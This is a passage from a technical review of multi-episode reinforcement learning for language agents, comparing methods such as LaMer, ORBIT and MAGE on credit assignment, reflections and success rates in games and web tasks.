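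Validation also becomes less reliable when the set is small and the program uses it repeatedly. Huai and colleagues had only 17 validation tasks for one mathematics benchmark, so one more success raises the score by almost 6 points. When many candidate texts are compared on the same few tasks, some will score best by luck. In their runs with Qwen3.8-27B, the score for questions about office documents reached 62.5% on 24 validation tasks but only 47.7% on the test set. On ALFWorld, it was 100% on 18 validation tasks and 84.3% on the test set. The gains they report are from the test tasks, which were not used to choose the text.

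## Training a model to learn across episodes

Better prompts and reflections don't change a model's weights, so how much it learns from past attempts still depends on abilities it already has. Frozen models often stop exploring early and repeat their failures. Multi-episode training tries to fix this by using RL to make a model better at learning from its context. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the model learns new tasks from its context.

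### An inner loop and an outer loop

Researchers call the general approach meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL). *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) describes an RL algorithm as a function that takes in data from past episodes and returns a policy. People usually design this function by hand, but in meta-RL it is learned. Meta-RL has an inner loop and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the agent collects data on one task and uses the function to adapt its policy. The outer loop adjusts the function across many tasks so that the adapted policies earn more reward.

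A language agent adapts across episodes by reading its own history. Jiang and colleagues write the policy in episode $n$ as $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s, \mathcal{H}^{(n)})$, where $\mathcal{H}^{(n)}$ is whatever the agent keeps from earlier episodes. The inner loop changes $\mathcal{H}$, and the outer loop changes the model's parameters $\theta$. In *RL²*, the hidden state of a recurrent network served as $\mathcal{H}$.

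In the maze, one run of the inner loop might be three attempts. The agent might find the exit in the first and use that knowledge in the second. The outer loop repeats this in many mazes and changes the weights so that the agent searches more usefully and makes better use of what it finds. The mazes have to differ because otherwise the weights could store the map.

Beck and colleagues define the goal of the outer loop as follows, in slightly simplified notation:

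$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{M}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{n=K+1}^{N} G(\tau^{(n)})\right]$$

$M$ is a randomly drawn task, $N$ is the number of episodes in a trial, and $G(\tau^{(n)})$ is the return of episode $n$. The returns of the first $K$ episodes don't count, so the agent can use those episodes to explore. With $K = 0$, every episode counts, so the agent has to weigh each risk against the reward it could lose. A larger $K$ allows bolder exploration.

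A whole trial can also be seen as one long episode in which the agent doesn't know which task it faces, so ordinary algorithms such as PPO and GRPO can run the outer loop. The trainer changes what the model keeps in its context and which rewards count towards an action, but the update rule can stay the same.

Beck and colleagues describe two drawbacks of meta-RL. It needs much more training data than learning a single policy, because it trains a learning procedure. That procedure is also specialized to the training tasks, so it may work less well on other kinds of tasks.

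### Independent and successive attempts

Jiang and colleagues gave their method, LaMer, the same number of attempts per update as the standard RL baselines. The table shows how the two procedures use these attempts.

| | Standard RL fine-tuning | LaMer |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per task and update | 24 single attempts | 8 trials of up to 3 attempts |
| Context at the start of an attempt | The task | The task, with earlier attempts and reflections from the same trial |
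| Sampling | All 24 attempts in parallel | 8 trials in parallel, but the attempts in each trial one after another |
| Rewards that count towards an action | Those later in the same attempt | Those later in the same attempt and in later attempts of the trial |
| Training time | Baseline | About twice as long |

Training takes longer because the hardware runs fewer attempts at once. A second attempt can't start until the first has ended and the model has written its reflection.

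Each attempt in a LaMer trial starts from the same state, such as a Minesweeper board with the mines in the same places, so what the agent learned in earlier attempts still holds. In ORBIT, the method of Lin and colleagues, the rules of the task stay fixed but each episode can start from a different state. For example, a rock-paper-scissors opponent keeps the same hidden preferences while its individual moves vary.

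### Passing credit back to earlier episodes

LaMer gives an action credit for what happens later in its own episode and, at a discount, for what happens in later episodes. With episodes numbered from 1 to $N$, the return of the action at step $t$ of episode $n$ is

$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}$$

The first term, $g_t^{(n)}$, is the ordinary return from step $t$ to the end of the episode. In the sum, $g_0^{(m)}$ is the full return of a later episode $m$, and $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ is the cross-episode discount, a number between 0 and 1.

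Suppose the agent fails twice in the maze and gets out on its third attempt. The reward for success is 1, rewards within an episode are not discounted, and $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ is 0.6, LaMer's default. The success comes two episodes after the first attempt and one after the second, so it contributes $0.6^2 = 0.36$ to every action in the first and 0.6 to every action in the second.

| Return of each action | Episode 1, failed | Episode 2, failed | Episode 3, succeeded |
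|---|---|---|---|
| Single-episode RL | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| LaMer | 0.36 | 0.6 | 1 |

In the actual experiments a success pays 10, which turns these figures into 3.6, 6 and 10.

Training may not reinforce failed attempts even if their return is positive, because the trainer compares returns within a group. If most of the other trials succeeded at the first attempt, their opening moves have a return of 1, and a return of 0.36 is below average. Training reinforces a failed first episode only if it leads to success sooner or more often than the group's other first episodes do.

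### What the discount decides

A LaMer trial ends at the first success, so the return from the start of the trial is $\gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,n-1}$ if episode $n$ succeeds and 0 if no episode does. If $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ is 1, the expected return is the probability of solving the task within three attempts, or pass@3. If $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ is 0, the first episode gets credit only for its own success.

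Two simple strategies show what happens in between. One agent ignores its history and gets out of the maze half the time. The other spends its whole first attempt drawing a map, never gets out during it, and always gets out on the second. Their expected returns are

$$0.5 + 0.25\,\gamma_{\text{traj}} + 0.125\,\gamma_{\text{traj}}^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \gamma_{\text{traj}}$$

With a discount factor of 0.6, the agent that learns nothing has an expected return of 0.695, higher than the mapmaker's 0.6. At 0.9, the mapmaker's return is higher, at 0.9 compared with about 0.83. Their returns are equal when the discount factor is about 0.76. Over three attempts the mapmaker always succeeds, while the other agent fails all three one time in eight, so a low discount factor can favour a strategy with a worse pass@3. Real agents usually explore and try to succeed in the same attempt, so the tradeoff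 is less sharp for them.

Jiang and colleagues trained models with several values of this setting. Intermediate values such as 0.6 gave the best success rate within three attempts for WebShop and for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, while 0.9 did better for Minesweeper. The best value has to be found by trial. Minesweeper's hidden mines make exploration more valuable than in Sokoban, where the whole board is visible, and this could explain the difference between those two games, but WebShop also hides information and did best with an intermediate value.

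The clearest evidence that passing credit back to earlier episodes matters comes from a search agent. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search*, Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion weights to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, reflect on its answer and try again. By default, earlier episodes got undiscounted credit for later ones ($\gamma = 1$), and the model averaged 46.0% on seven sets of questions. Without that credit ($\gamma = 0$), the average fell to 43.8%, even though every episode was still rewarded for its own answer and later episodes could still read earlier ones. A model trained on single episodes scored 43.5%, so removing the credit eliminated almost all of the gain over single-episode training.

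At test time, this agent sees no reward, so it isn't doing in-context RL by the definition used so far. The test still isolates the part of the agent's training method that LaMer also uses.

### Training the reflections

After a failed episode, LaMer shows the model what it did and asks it to find its mistakes and write an improved plan. Because the model writes this reflection itself, the outer loop can train it like any other action. The reward comes from the next episode, so training makes reflections that precede a success more likely, relative to others in the group, and those that precede another failure less likely.

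In the example of two failures followed by a success, the second reflection gets full credit. If only the next episode counts, the first reflection gets none, even if it proposed the search that made the third attempt succeed. An appendix of the paper instead refers to the reward of "subsequent episodes", which would give the first reflection a share too.

This reward measures whether a reflection helps, not whether it is correct. In one example from Jiang and colleagues, a trained Minesweeper agent recommends opening a cell because no revealed cell is next to it, then writes that the cell is next to a revealed 2. A reflection that contradicts itself like this can still help if it sends the agent to a part of the board it hasn't tried.

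*Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025), an earlier method, trains only the model's reflections. The model attempts a task, reflects if it fails, and tries once more. If the second attempt succeeds, GRPO rewards the tokens of the reflection and sets the advantage of all other tokens to zero. The aim is to teach the model to reflect well in general without training it on particular answers. However, the first attempt gets no credit for having been informative, so this method gives the model no reason to explore.

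### Counting successes

ORBIT has no discount and no separate reward for reflections. A trial consists of three episodes, and its reward is the number of episodes in which the agent completed the task:

$$R(M;\tau) = \sum_{e=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\{\text{episode } e \text{ succeeded}\}$$

Lin and colleagues train one model on five games, including Minesweeper, Wordle and a simplified blackjack. They ignore any points a game awards along the way, because games with large scores would otherwise have too much influence on the weights, and a model could learn to collect points without finishing the task.

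Maximising the number of successes is the same as minimising in-context regret, which is how much less reward the agent earns over the trial than the best policy would. The best policy's reward doesn't depend on the agent, so regret can fall only if the expected number of successes rises. However, the best policy is the best for that particular task, including its hidden parts, so an agent that starts without a map will usually have some regret however well it learns. A good learner's regret stops growing once it has the information it needs.

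Lin and colleagues update the weights with GRPO, but they compare whole trials instead of single attempts. For each task, they sample four trials and calculate each trial's advantage by subtracting the group's mean number of successes from the trial's number, without dividing by the standard deviation. If four trials in a maze have 2, 1, 0 and 1 successes, the mean is 1 and the advantages are +1, 0, −1 and 0. The last two columns of the table show what the opening episode alone would receive under other rules, again after subtracting the group's mean.

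| Trial | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Successes | ORBIT: advantage of the whole trial | LaMer's returns: advantage of episode 1 | Single-episode RL: advantage of episode 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded | 2 | +1 | +0.11 | −0.25 |
| 2 | Succeeded | Failed | Failed | 1 | 0 | +0.51 | +0.75 |
| 3 | Failed | Failed | Failed | 0 | −1 | −0.49 | −0.25 |
| 4 | Failed | Failed | Succeeded | 1 | 0 | −0.13 | −0.25 |

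In trial 1, the agent failed its first episode and then succeeded twice. Single-episode RL would make the moves of that failed episode less likely, but ORBIT makes them more likely because every token in the trial gets an advantage of +1. Training can therefore favour a search that doesn't help until the next attempt.

LaMer and ORBIT rank different openings first. LaMer's returns favor the opening in trial 2, which led to success soonest, and a LaMer trial would have ended there. ORBIT ranks the opening in trial 1 higher because the agent could use what it had learned more than once. A user who needs a task done once would prefer LaMer's ranking, while one who needs it done repeatedly would prefer ORBIT's.

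ORBIT's count also ignores order. Trial 4, where the agent eventually got out, earns the same reward as trial 2, where it got out at once and then failed twice. If each of the four trials had one success, the group would not change the weights.

Xiao and colleagues' method gives each episode its own advantage. It compares each episode with the same-numbered episode in the other trials, then adds up the differences from that episode to the end of the trial. In trial 2, with no discount, the three episodes would get advantages of 0, −1 and about −0.67, so the successful first episode no longer gets the same advantage as the two failures that followed it.

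### Rewarding only the last episode

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, train agents that play several games against the same opponent and should end up exploiting its weaknesses. For this purpose it matters little how the first games go. The reward for an episode is its improvement on the one before:

$$\mathcal{R}_n = R(\tau_n) - R(\tau_{n-1}), \qquad R(\tau_0) = 0$$

The rewards over a trial add up to the return of the last episode, because the earlier returns cancel. Two failures followed by a success total 1, and two successes followed by a failure total 0. Yang and colleagues warn that performance in the first two of their three episodes may be worse than under other methods, since the objective doesn't reward it.

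The cancellation is exact only without a discount. Yang and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.6, as LaMer does, so a later loss takes away only part of the credit for an early success, and their agent still has some incentive to win early.

Xiao and colleagues tried free exploration more directly by setting the reward of the first two of four episodes to zero during training. This raised the score on a set of questions that take long searches from 41.3% to 43.2%, but lowered it on all seven other sets, by 0.3 to 4.2 points. When a question can often be answered on the first try, ignoring early answers discards useful rewards.

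### Continuing after a success

Because LaMer stops at the first success, every later episode follows a failure. The model never practises repeating something that worked, and copying a earlier attempt in full can't help when the start and the rules are the same. ORBIT always runs all three episodes, so an agent that solves a fixed maze in the first episode can collect two more rewards by repeating its route.

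That makes a high number of successes harder to interpret. Kwon and colleagues found that frozen models often imitate the attempts in their context regardless of reward, and such a model would do well at repeating a success. ORBIT therefore rewards both working out a solution from failures and remembering one. Counting only the trials that began with a failure would separate these two abilities. Some of ORBIT's training games also make copying less useful, because the opponent's moves or the cards change between episodes.

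### What fits in the context

By default, LaMer's agent keeps both its earlier attempts and its reflections. Jiang and colleagues also trained versions that keep only one of the two. The table gives the success rate within three attempts.

| Kept between episodes | Sokoban | Minesweeper | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts only | 34.8% | 69.5% | 89.3% |
| Reflections only | 56.4% | 80.5% | 92.8% |
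| Both | 55.9% | 74.4% | 89.1% |

Reflections alone did best in every environment, though by only half a point in Sokoban. Jiang and colleagues suspect that a short text gives the agent clearer guidance. This would fit Kwon and colleagues' finding that frozen models copied far less when written advice replaced the old attempts. Yang and colleagues also keep only reflections.

Lin and colleagues took the opposite approach in ORBIT, which keeps the full record and never prompts the model for a reflection, because they wanted to measure the effect of multi-episode training without other aids. The model still wrote something like reflections. At the start of its third attempt at a maze, for example, it summed up in its reasoning where the first two had gone wrong, then took a new route. This wasn't entirely spontaneous, since the prompt includes an instruction to use information from earlier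 episodes. But it suggests that a separate reflection step matters less for a model that reasons at length before each move. ORBIT runs with the model's thinking mode on, unlike LaMer.

A full record uses many tokens. An ORBIT trial has to fit into 32,768 tokens, which leaves about 1,200 per move in a maze with three episodes of up to nine moves. If a trial exceeds the limit, the program cuts it off and gives it a reward of 0, even if it already contained successes. The outer loop therefore also teaches the model to be brief, which may discourage the long searches and careful notes that harder tasks need.

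The problem grows with more episodes because each one makes the record longer. Xiao and colleagues tested a version that keeps only the previous episode. It did worse than the full version on seven of eight sets of questions, but better than a model trained on single episodes on all eight. For question answering, this is a reasonable way to shorten the record. In the maze, an agent that found the key in its first attempt and the exit in its second would have no record of the key's location by its third, unless it had written the location down.

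### Where credit assignment breaks down

Credit assignment, or working out which actions deserve credit for a reward, gets harder as the distance between action and reward grows. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of the problem, puts a typical agent's trajectory at 10 to over 100 turns, and multi-episode training strings several of these together. Plain GRPO then gives all their tokens the same advantage, which *AgentOPSD* (2026) criticises even for single episodes because it doesn't distinguish between turns.

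If the agent in trial 1 had spent its first episode walking into the same wall and then got out twice by luck, ORBIT would have reinforced the wall-walking just as it would a good search. Over many trials this noise averages out, because useless first episodes lead to success no more often than average. But with four trials per task, each update contains a lot of it.

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reinforcement Learning via Pivotal-Aware Self-Feedback Retry*, studied a case where errors in assigning credit are systematic. Their agent reflects on a failure, identifies its first mistake and retries from that point. With LaMer's return, a successful retry would also reward the mistake and everything after it, so Guo and colleagues pass credit back only to the moves before the mistake. On Minesweeper, the agent solved 78.1% of boards within three attempts with this rule and 54.6%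 without it. Retrying from the start reached 61.5%, so retrying from the mistake did better only when the credit was corrected.

Their rule assumes that nothing after the mistake was worth doing. In the failed maze attempt where the agent found the exit before the key, its mistake was going to the exit first, but doing so showed it where the exit was. The rule would give the moves to the exit no credit. It also depends on the model correctly identifying the turn where the mistake happened, and on an environment that can restart from the middle of an attempt, which a real website may not allow.

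Comparing trials is also difficult. GRPO assumes that the attempts in a group face the same situation, but by the second episode each trial has a different history. One agent may have a nearly complete map and another only a list of walls. In *Memory-R2*, Yan, Bahloul and colleagues (2026) describe this problem for models that maintain a memory over long series of conversations, and call the resulting credit noisy or biased. Xiao and colleagues point out that an average over other trials does not bias the update, because it doesn't depend on the action being judged. The update is still noisy, because an ordinary second episode with a good map may score higher than a clever one without a map.

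To reduce the noise, Yan and colleagues select some of the conversations, restore the memory to its state just before each one, and run that conversation several times. All attempts at a conversation start with the same memory, so differences in reward come from what the model did next. They also compare complete runs, because the short reruns don't measure whether a memory will be useful much later. The reruns require extra computation.

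LaMer's default optimizer, GiGPO, is finer-grained than GRPO because it also compares actions that agents took in the same state. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) points out that two states can have the same description but leave different problems to solve. This could easily happen across episodes. An agent on the starting square needs to search in its first attempt, but may need to walk straight to the key in its third. Taking the history into account can distinguish these cases, but it leaves fewer matching cases to compare.

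The hardest problem arises at the start of training. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu et al., 2020) describes a chicken-and-egg problem in methods that learn exploration and exploitation from the same final reward. Good exploration is rewarded only if the agent can already use the information it finds, but the agent can learn to use that information only if it explores well enough to find it. If the agent finds the right information in the first episode and then fails to use it, the low reward teaches it to stop looking for that information.

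Liu and colleagues avoid this by training the two skills separately. Each training environment has an identification number, so the agent can first learn to solve the environments by number, without exploring. It then learns to explore to recover the information that the number provided. LaMer and ORBIT train the skills together and rely on the base model being able to make some use of its history from the start. That is a fairly safe assumption for a pretrained language model on simple games, but it would fail for models like the four that solved none of Potapov's mazes even with notes. An informative first episode would not increase such a model's reward, so training would not reinforce it.

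## Experiments with repeated attempts at one task

Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, started out capable enough for multi-episode training to work. Before training, it solved at most 13% of the tasks in each of three environments within three attempts, even when Jiang and colleagues prompted it to reason step by step or write reflections. After LaMer's training, it solved between 56% and 89%. Standard RL fine-tuning also brought large gains, so LaMer should be judged by how much it improves on standard RL.

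### LaMer's first and third attempts

The strongest baseline was GiGPO, which LaMer also uses as its optimizer. The GiGPO and LaMer models trained on the same number of attempts. The puzzles used 6×6 boards, with two boxes in Sokoban and three mines in Minesweeper.

| Success rate | Sokoban | Minesweeper | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO, first attempt | 41.6% | 52.0% | 73.4% |
| LaMer, first attempt | 42.4% | 44.1% | 67.8% |
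| GiGPO, within three attempts | 44.1% | 55.1% | 75.2% |
| GiGPO with its history in the prompt, within three attempts | 47.9% | 60.4% | 74.0% |
| LaMer, within three attempts | 55.9% | 74.4% | 89.1% |

Within three attempts, LaMer led GiGPO without history by 11.8 points in Sokoban, 19.3 in Minesweeper and 13.9 in WebShop. (The paper's abstract swaps the last two margins.) On the first attempt, LaMer was about level in Sokoban but 7.9 points behind in Minesweeper and 5.6 in WebShop, so GiGPO would be the better choice in those two environments when only one attempt is possible.

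The choice of baseline matters a lot in Sokoban. Plain GRPO solved 27.0% of the puzzles within three attempts. GiGPO solved 17 percentage points more, and LaMer improved on GiGPO by less than that.

LaMer's advantage comes from its retries after a failure. Of the Minesweeper boards it failed on the first attempt, it solved 54% in the next two attempts, while GiGPO without history solved 6%. The corresponding shares were 23% and 4% in Sokoban, and 66% and 7% in WebShop.

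GiGPO's shares are low partly because its attempts at a task were so similar. If all boards were equally hard, three independent attempts with a 52% chance each would solve about 89% of them. GiGPO solved 55.1%. Differences in difficulty explain some of that gap, but Jiang and colleagues also measured the variety directly, as the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of attempts at a task that follow the same sequence $i$ of states and actions. Four identical walks through a maze have an entropy of 0, and four different ones have an entropy of $\log 4$, or about 1.39. The untrained model's attempts varied most and those of the model with standard RL varied least, with LaMer's in between. Variety is not the same as useful exploration, since the untrained model also had the lowest success rates. But it does give a second attempt a chance to turn out differently.

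The fourth row of the table is a fairer test because the GiGPO model could read its earlier attempts and reflections, as LaMer's model does. Access to this record helped slightly in Sokoban and Minesweeper and hurt slightly in WebShop. LaMer still led by 8.0, 14.0 and 15.1 points, respectively, so access to the record explains only a small part of the difference. Jiang and colleagues did not test LaMer's model without its record, a comparison that would have shown how much of the gain comes from variety alone.

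The table shows scores for LaMer's default version. With only reflections in its context, LaMer scored 80.5% in Minesweeper, 20 points above GiGPO with history. But LaMer's training took about twice as long for the same number of attempts.

### Another model, harder puzzles and new household tasks

With Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights), LaMer already led on the first attempt, by 17.6% to 5.9% in Sokoban and by 47.7% to 39.1% in Minesweeper. Within three attempts, it led by 20.3% to 6.3% in Sokoban and by 65.6% to 42.2% in Minesweeper. The second and third attempts added only 2.7 points to LaMer's Sokoban score, so most of its lead there did not come from learning from earlier attempts at test time. Multi-episode training seems to have made this model better at Sokoban in general, perhaps because the extra attempts within a trial produced more successes to learn from.

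Jiang and colleagues also tested the trained Qwen models on puzzles with more boxes or mines than those used in training. Both models did worse as the difficulty rose, but LaMer's stayed ahead at every level. At the hardest level, it led by 10 points in Sokoban, close to its lead on the original puzzles, and by 5 in Minesweeper, down from 19. The Minesweeper lead may have shrunk because what the model learned carried over only in part, or because both models solved too few of the hardest boards for a large gap to appear.

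In ALFWorld, the models trained on four kinds of household task and then also faced two other kinds.

| Task | Part of training? | Prompting only | Standard RL | LaMer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an object somewhere | Yes | 91.9% | 95.5% | 97.7% |
| Examine an object under a lamp | Yes | 52.9% | 83.0% | 100.0% |
| Clean an object and put it away | Yes | 48.4% | 67.9% | 90.2% |
| Heat an object and put it away | Yes | 44.8% | 86.6% | 89.5% |
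| Cool an object and put it away | No | 42.8% | 58.1% | 81.0% |
| Put two objects somewhere | No | 21.2% | 36.0% | 50.2% |

LaMer beat standard RL by 22.9 and 14.2 points on the two new kinds of task. It also won by 22.3 points on cleaning, which both models had practised, so its advantage isn't specific to new tasks. The new tasks also closely resemble the old ones. Cooling an object, for example, differs from heating it mainly in which appliance the agent uses.

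Jiang and colleagues do not say how many attempts these figures cover, but it was probably more than one. Their scores with prompting only average about 50%. *SkillRise* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on a rival training method, reports that the same model, when prompted, solved 25% of ALFWorld tasks on the first attempt and 57% within three. If Jiang and colleagues' ALFWorld figures do cover several attempts, they mix the ability to handle a new kind of task with the ability to recover from a failure.

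### ORBIT in two unseen games

Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and blackjack, with 512 instances of each. To rule out that the model had simply memorized how an environment works, they tested it on two kinds of game that were absent from training, using 256 mazes and 256 games of Mastermind.

In Maze, the agent sees only the four squares next to it and has nine moves to reach the goal. In Mastermind, it has three guesses to find a code of three different digits from 1 to 6. After each guess, it learns how many digits are in the right place and how many belong elsewhere in the code. Every model played three episodes of each instance and could read its earlier episodes. The baseline had trained on the same five games with rewards for single episodes.

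The measure is the success rate in the third episode alone. A per-episode rate can fall from one episode to the next, unlike LaMer's figure, which covers three attempts together.

| Success rate in the third episode | Untrained model | Single-episode RL | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 22% | 45% | 55% |
| Mastermind | 27% | 21% | 59% |

The Mastermind result is the strongest evidence for multi-episode training in this study. ORBIT scored 38 points above the baseline, far more than chance could explain with 256 games. The baseline scored 6 points below the untrained model, but that gap could be chance. ORBIT's 10-point lead in Maze is less certain. If each model played each maze once, the 95% margin of error on that lead is about 9 points, not counting variation between training runs.

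Single-episode RL may have failed to help in Mastermind because the model was never trained on prompts containing a record of earlier episodes, which its prompt did contain by the third episode. Lin and colleagues report that the model's success rate levelled off or fell as the episodes went on, while ORBIT's rose in both games.

ORBIT still left a lot of room for improvement. There are only 120 possible codes, and the code stays the same across episodes, so a careful player should know it by the start of the third episode, after six guesses with feedback. ORBIT found the code in 59% of games, and some of those successes may have repeated a code it had already found.

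To measure exploration, Lin and colleagues counted how many new states an agent reached after it had failed.

| New states reached, on average | Untrained model | Single-episode RL | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second episode, after one failure | 1.64 | 4.11 | 4.69 |
| Third episode, after two failures | 0.94 | 1.27 | 1.48 |

Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that ORBIT learns to try something different after a failure. But single-episode RL produced about four fifths of the increase in the second episode, and ORBIT leads it by only 0.58 states there and 0.21 in the third. The averages also cover different instances, since the models failed on different ones. Such a small difference is unlikely to explain all of ORBIT's advantage. Better use of what the agent had already seen is a more likely source, though the study does not measure that separately.

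### The comparison with GPT-5.2

The paper's most prominent claim is that a larger version of ORBIT, based on Qwen3-14B, matches GPT-5.2 on unseen games. The comparison averages the Maze and Mastermind success rates for each episode. GPT-5.2 ran with high reasoning effort and without training on these games.

A training run saves several versions of a model, called checkpoints, and the choice among them affects the result. Lin and colleagues compared the 8B model with RL using the checkpoint from the 100th and final update. For their comparison of model sizes, which includes the 14B model, they used whichever of the run's checkpoints had the highest third-episode success on Maze and Mastermind, which are also the test games.

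This choice favors the 14B model, because even if several checkpoints were equally good, one would score highest by luck, and picking it could add a few points. There was no similar choice among versions of GPT-5.2. The figure comparing the two models does not name the checkpoint, but it probably shows the selected one, since the 14B model otherwise appears only in the comparison of sizes.

Although the games are described as "unseen", Mastermind is also much like Wordle, one of ORBIT's training games. In both, the player guesses a hidden sequence and gets feedback on correct and misplaced symbols. This similarity does not explain ORBIT's lead over single-episode RL, which also trained on Wordle, but it does give ORBIT an advantage over a general model. The results suggest that a small model with suitable training can match a much larger one without it in two short games. GPT-5.2 dates from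 December 2025 and is no longer current, so the results do not show how ORBIT compares with today's best models.

Among the Qwen models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, size helped most in the third episode and least in the first, where the 14B model sometimes did worse. Lin and colleagues suggest that larger models spend more of the first episode gathering information. Their method of choosing checkpoints could also contribute, because it favored success in the third episode and ignored the first.

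### A search agent that sees no reward

Xiao and colleagues' search agent gets no reward at test time, so any improvement has to come from reading and rethinking its earlier searches.

The single-episode baseline was Search-R1, which rewards only the final answer. With a 7-billion-weight model, Search-R1 scored 42.1% in the paper's main results but 43.5% in the test of cross-episode credit, so the size of the agent's lead is somewhat uncertain. With a 3-billion-weight model, the agent averaged 41.4% and Search-R1 34.7%. Two competing methods use outside models to help reward individual steps, and the better of them scored 43.4% with the larger model and 38.0% with the smaller one.

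Xiao and colleagues gave Search-R1 extra attempts in two ways. In one, the model reflected on its earlier answers and tried again, as their own agent does. In the other, it answered several times independently, and its most common answer was used as the final one. Their agent, which had multi-episode training, beat both versions. Reflection improved Search-R1 only marginally, while their agent kept improving when it had more turns than the three it had trained with.

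This agrees with the results from LaMer and ORBIT. In all three studies, models with single-episode training benefited little from reading their own earlier attempts, and sometimes did worse with them. Models with multi-episode training benefited much more from reading theirs.

### Opponents with hidden habits

With MAGE, Yang and colleagues tested whether an agent can learn about another player, rather than about a fixed Minesweeper board or maze. They trained Qwen3-4B on tic-tac-toe and on Kuhn poker, a two-player game with three cards. In tic-tac-toe, some of the training opponents searched ahead by simulating games, some preferred certain patterns of moves, and some played at random. The poker opponents ranged from conservative to aggressive. The agent had to work out from earlier games which kind of opponent it faced.

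Each opponent keeps one strategy for the whole trial, so the experiments show whether an agent can identify an opponent and exploit its weaknesses. Yang and colleagues present this as adaptation to changing environments, but the experiments do not test whether the agent would notice a change of strategy halfway through.

In tic-tac-toe against a search program, MAGE succeeded in 67.2% of trials, LaMer in 60.2%, GiGPO in 41.4%, and the frozen model with Reflexion in 24.2%. The two multi-episode training methods, MAGE and LaMer, thus did much better than GiGPO, which uses single-episode RL. The 7-point gap between MAGE and LaMer could easily be chance if the test had 128 trials, a number that fits all the reported rates.

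Kuhn poker left almost no room for improvement, because the frozen model already succeeded 64.8% of the time and the theoretical maximum against these opponents was 65.6%, a difference of one success in 128 trials. MAGE and GiGPO both reached the maximum, while LaMer scored 59.4%, below the frozen model.

The tic-tac-toe agent also played against a stronger search program that it had not met in training. Its share of draws rose from 81.2% in the first episode to 100% in the last. Winning against this program is nearly impossible, so the agent improved by learning to stop losing rather than by exploiting a weakness in its opponent.

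Two further experiments show that the mix of opponents matters. When the training opponents leaned towards the pattern-based players, success against the search program fell from 67.2% to 57.8%. It fell to 54.7% when the trainer compared trials across different kinds of opponent. A win over a random player is weak evidence of good play, so comparing it with a loss to a search program rewards the agent for having had an easy opponent.

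MAGE also did well in single-player environments. In Sokoban, its success rate rose from 40.6% in the first episode to 77.3%, compared with 71.9% for GiGPO. In WebShop, it rose from 66.4% to 100% by the fifth episode, compared with 79.7% for GiGPO. The low starting rates are expected because MAGE's objective mainly rewards the last episode. It is unclear how many attempts the final figures cover, since the paper refers to the third episode, the fifth and, for ALFWorld, success within ten attempts.

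### LaMer in later studies

Several papers have since used LaMer as a baseline for their own methods, which makes them a partial replication. They include *SkillRise*, *MAGE* and *RetroAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). *RetroAgent*, whose method stores lessons from past attempts and rewards partial progress, used Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights, while the others used Qwen3-4B. Each cell in the table gives LaMer's success rate first and GiGPO's second.

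| Study | ALFWorld | Sokoban | Minesweeper | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, within three attempts | – | 55.9%, 44.1% | 74.4%, 55.1% | 89.1%, 75.2% | – |
| Lu and colleagues, within three attempts | 91.4%, 89.1% | – | – | 94.5%, 80.5% | 46.8%, 55.5% |
| Yang and colleagues, final episode | 89.8%, 88.3% | 68.8%, 71.9% | – | 70.3%, 79.7% | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | 82.3%, 90.8% | 14.3%, 21.9% | 33.3%, 41.1% | 61.7%, 72.8% | – |

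LaMer led in all three comparisons in its own paper but in only three of the ten from later papers. The later results may understate what LaMer can do, because its best settings vary between environments and the researchers had little reason to tune it carefully. Even so, they show that LaMer does not always outperform GiGPO.

The closest replication, by Lu and colleagues, found the original pattern of a weaker start and a stronger finish for LaMer in two of three environments. It used the same base model and again gave LaMer and GiGPO equal numbers of attempts in training. On the first attempt, LaMer was behind in all three environments, by 3.1 to 6.9 points. Within three attempts, it was well ahead in WebShop and slightly ahead in ALFWorld. It stayed behind in ScienceWorld, where the two extra attempts added 5.4 points to its score and 9.4 to GiGPO's.

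The weaker start may also explain the last row of the table. If the figures there are success rates for single attempts, they leave out the later attempts, where LaMer usually gains. Zhang and colleagues also took GiGPO's scores from earlier work, so the two methods may not have been tested under the same conditions.

Yang and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the original ones. In Sokoban, GiGPO scored 71.9% in their study and 44.1% in Jiang and colleagues' study. Yang and colleagues let the model reason at length before it acted, while Jiang and colleagues turned that mode off, and a stronger agent has less room to improve on later attempts. The WebShop results are more puzzling. When Yang and colleagues replaced MAGE's reward with one like LaMer's, the agent's success rate on WebShop rose by only about 0.8 points over the episodes. LaMer gained 21 points over three attempts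 in its own paper and 20 in Lu and colleagues' replication. One possible cause is the reward for failure, which was −10 in Yang and colleagues' set-up and 0 in the original, but they did not test this.

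## Experiments with sequences of related tasks

When an agent retries the same task, it can reuse a route or a code it has already found. That doesn't work if every task is new, but the agent can still learn from its history if the tasks share a latent, a hidden rule that it can discover only by acting. Suppose each attempt takes place in a different maze, but the key is always two squares from the start. Copying an old route wouldn't help, but an agent that noticed the rule would find each new key sooner.

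### A number game with a hidden pattern

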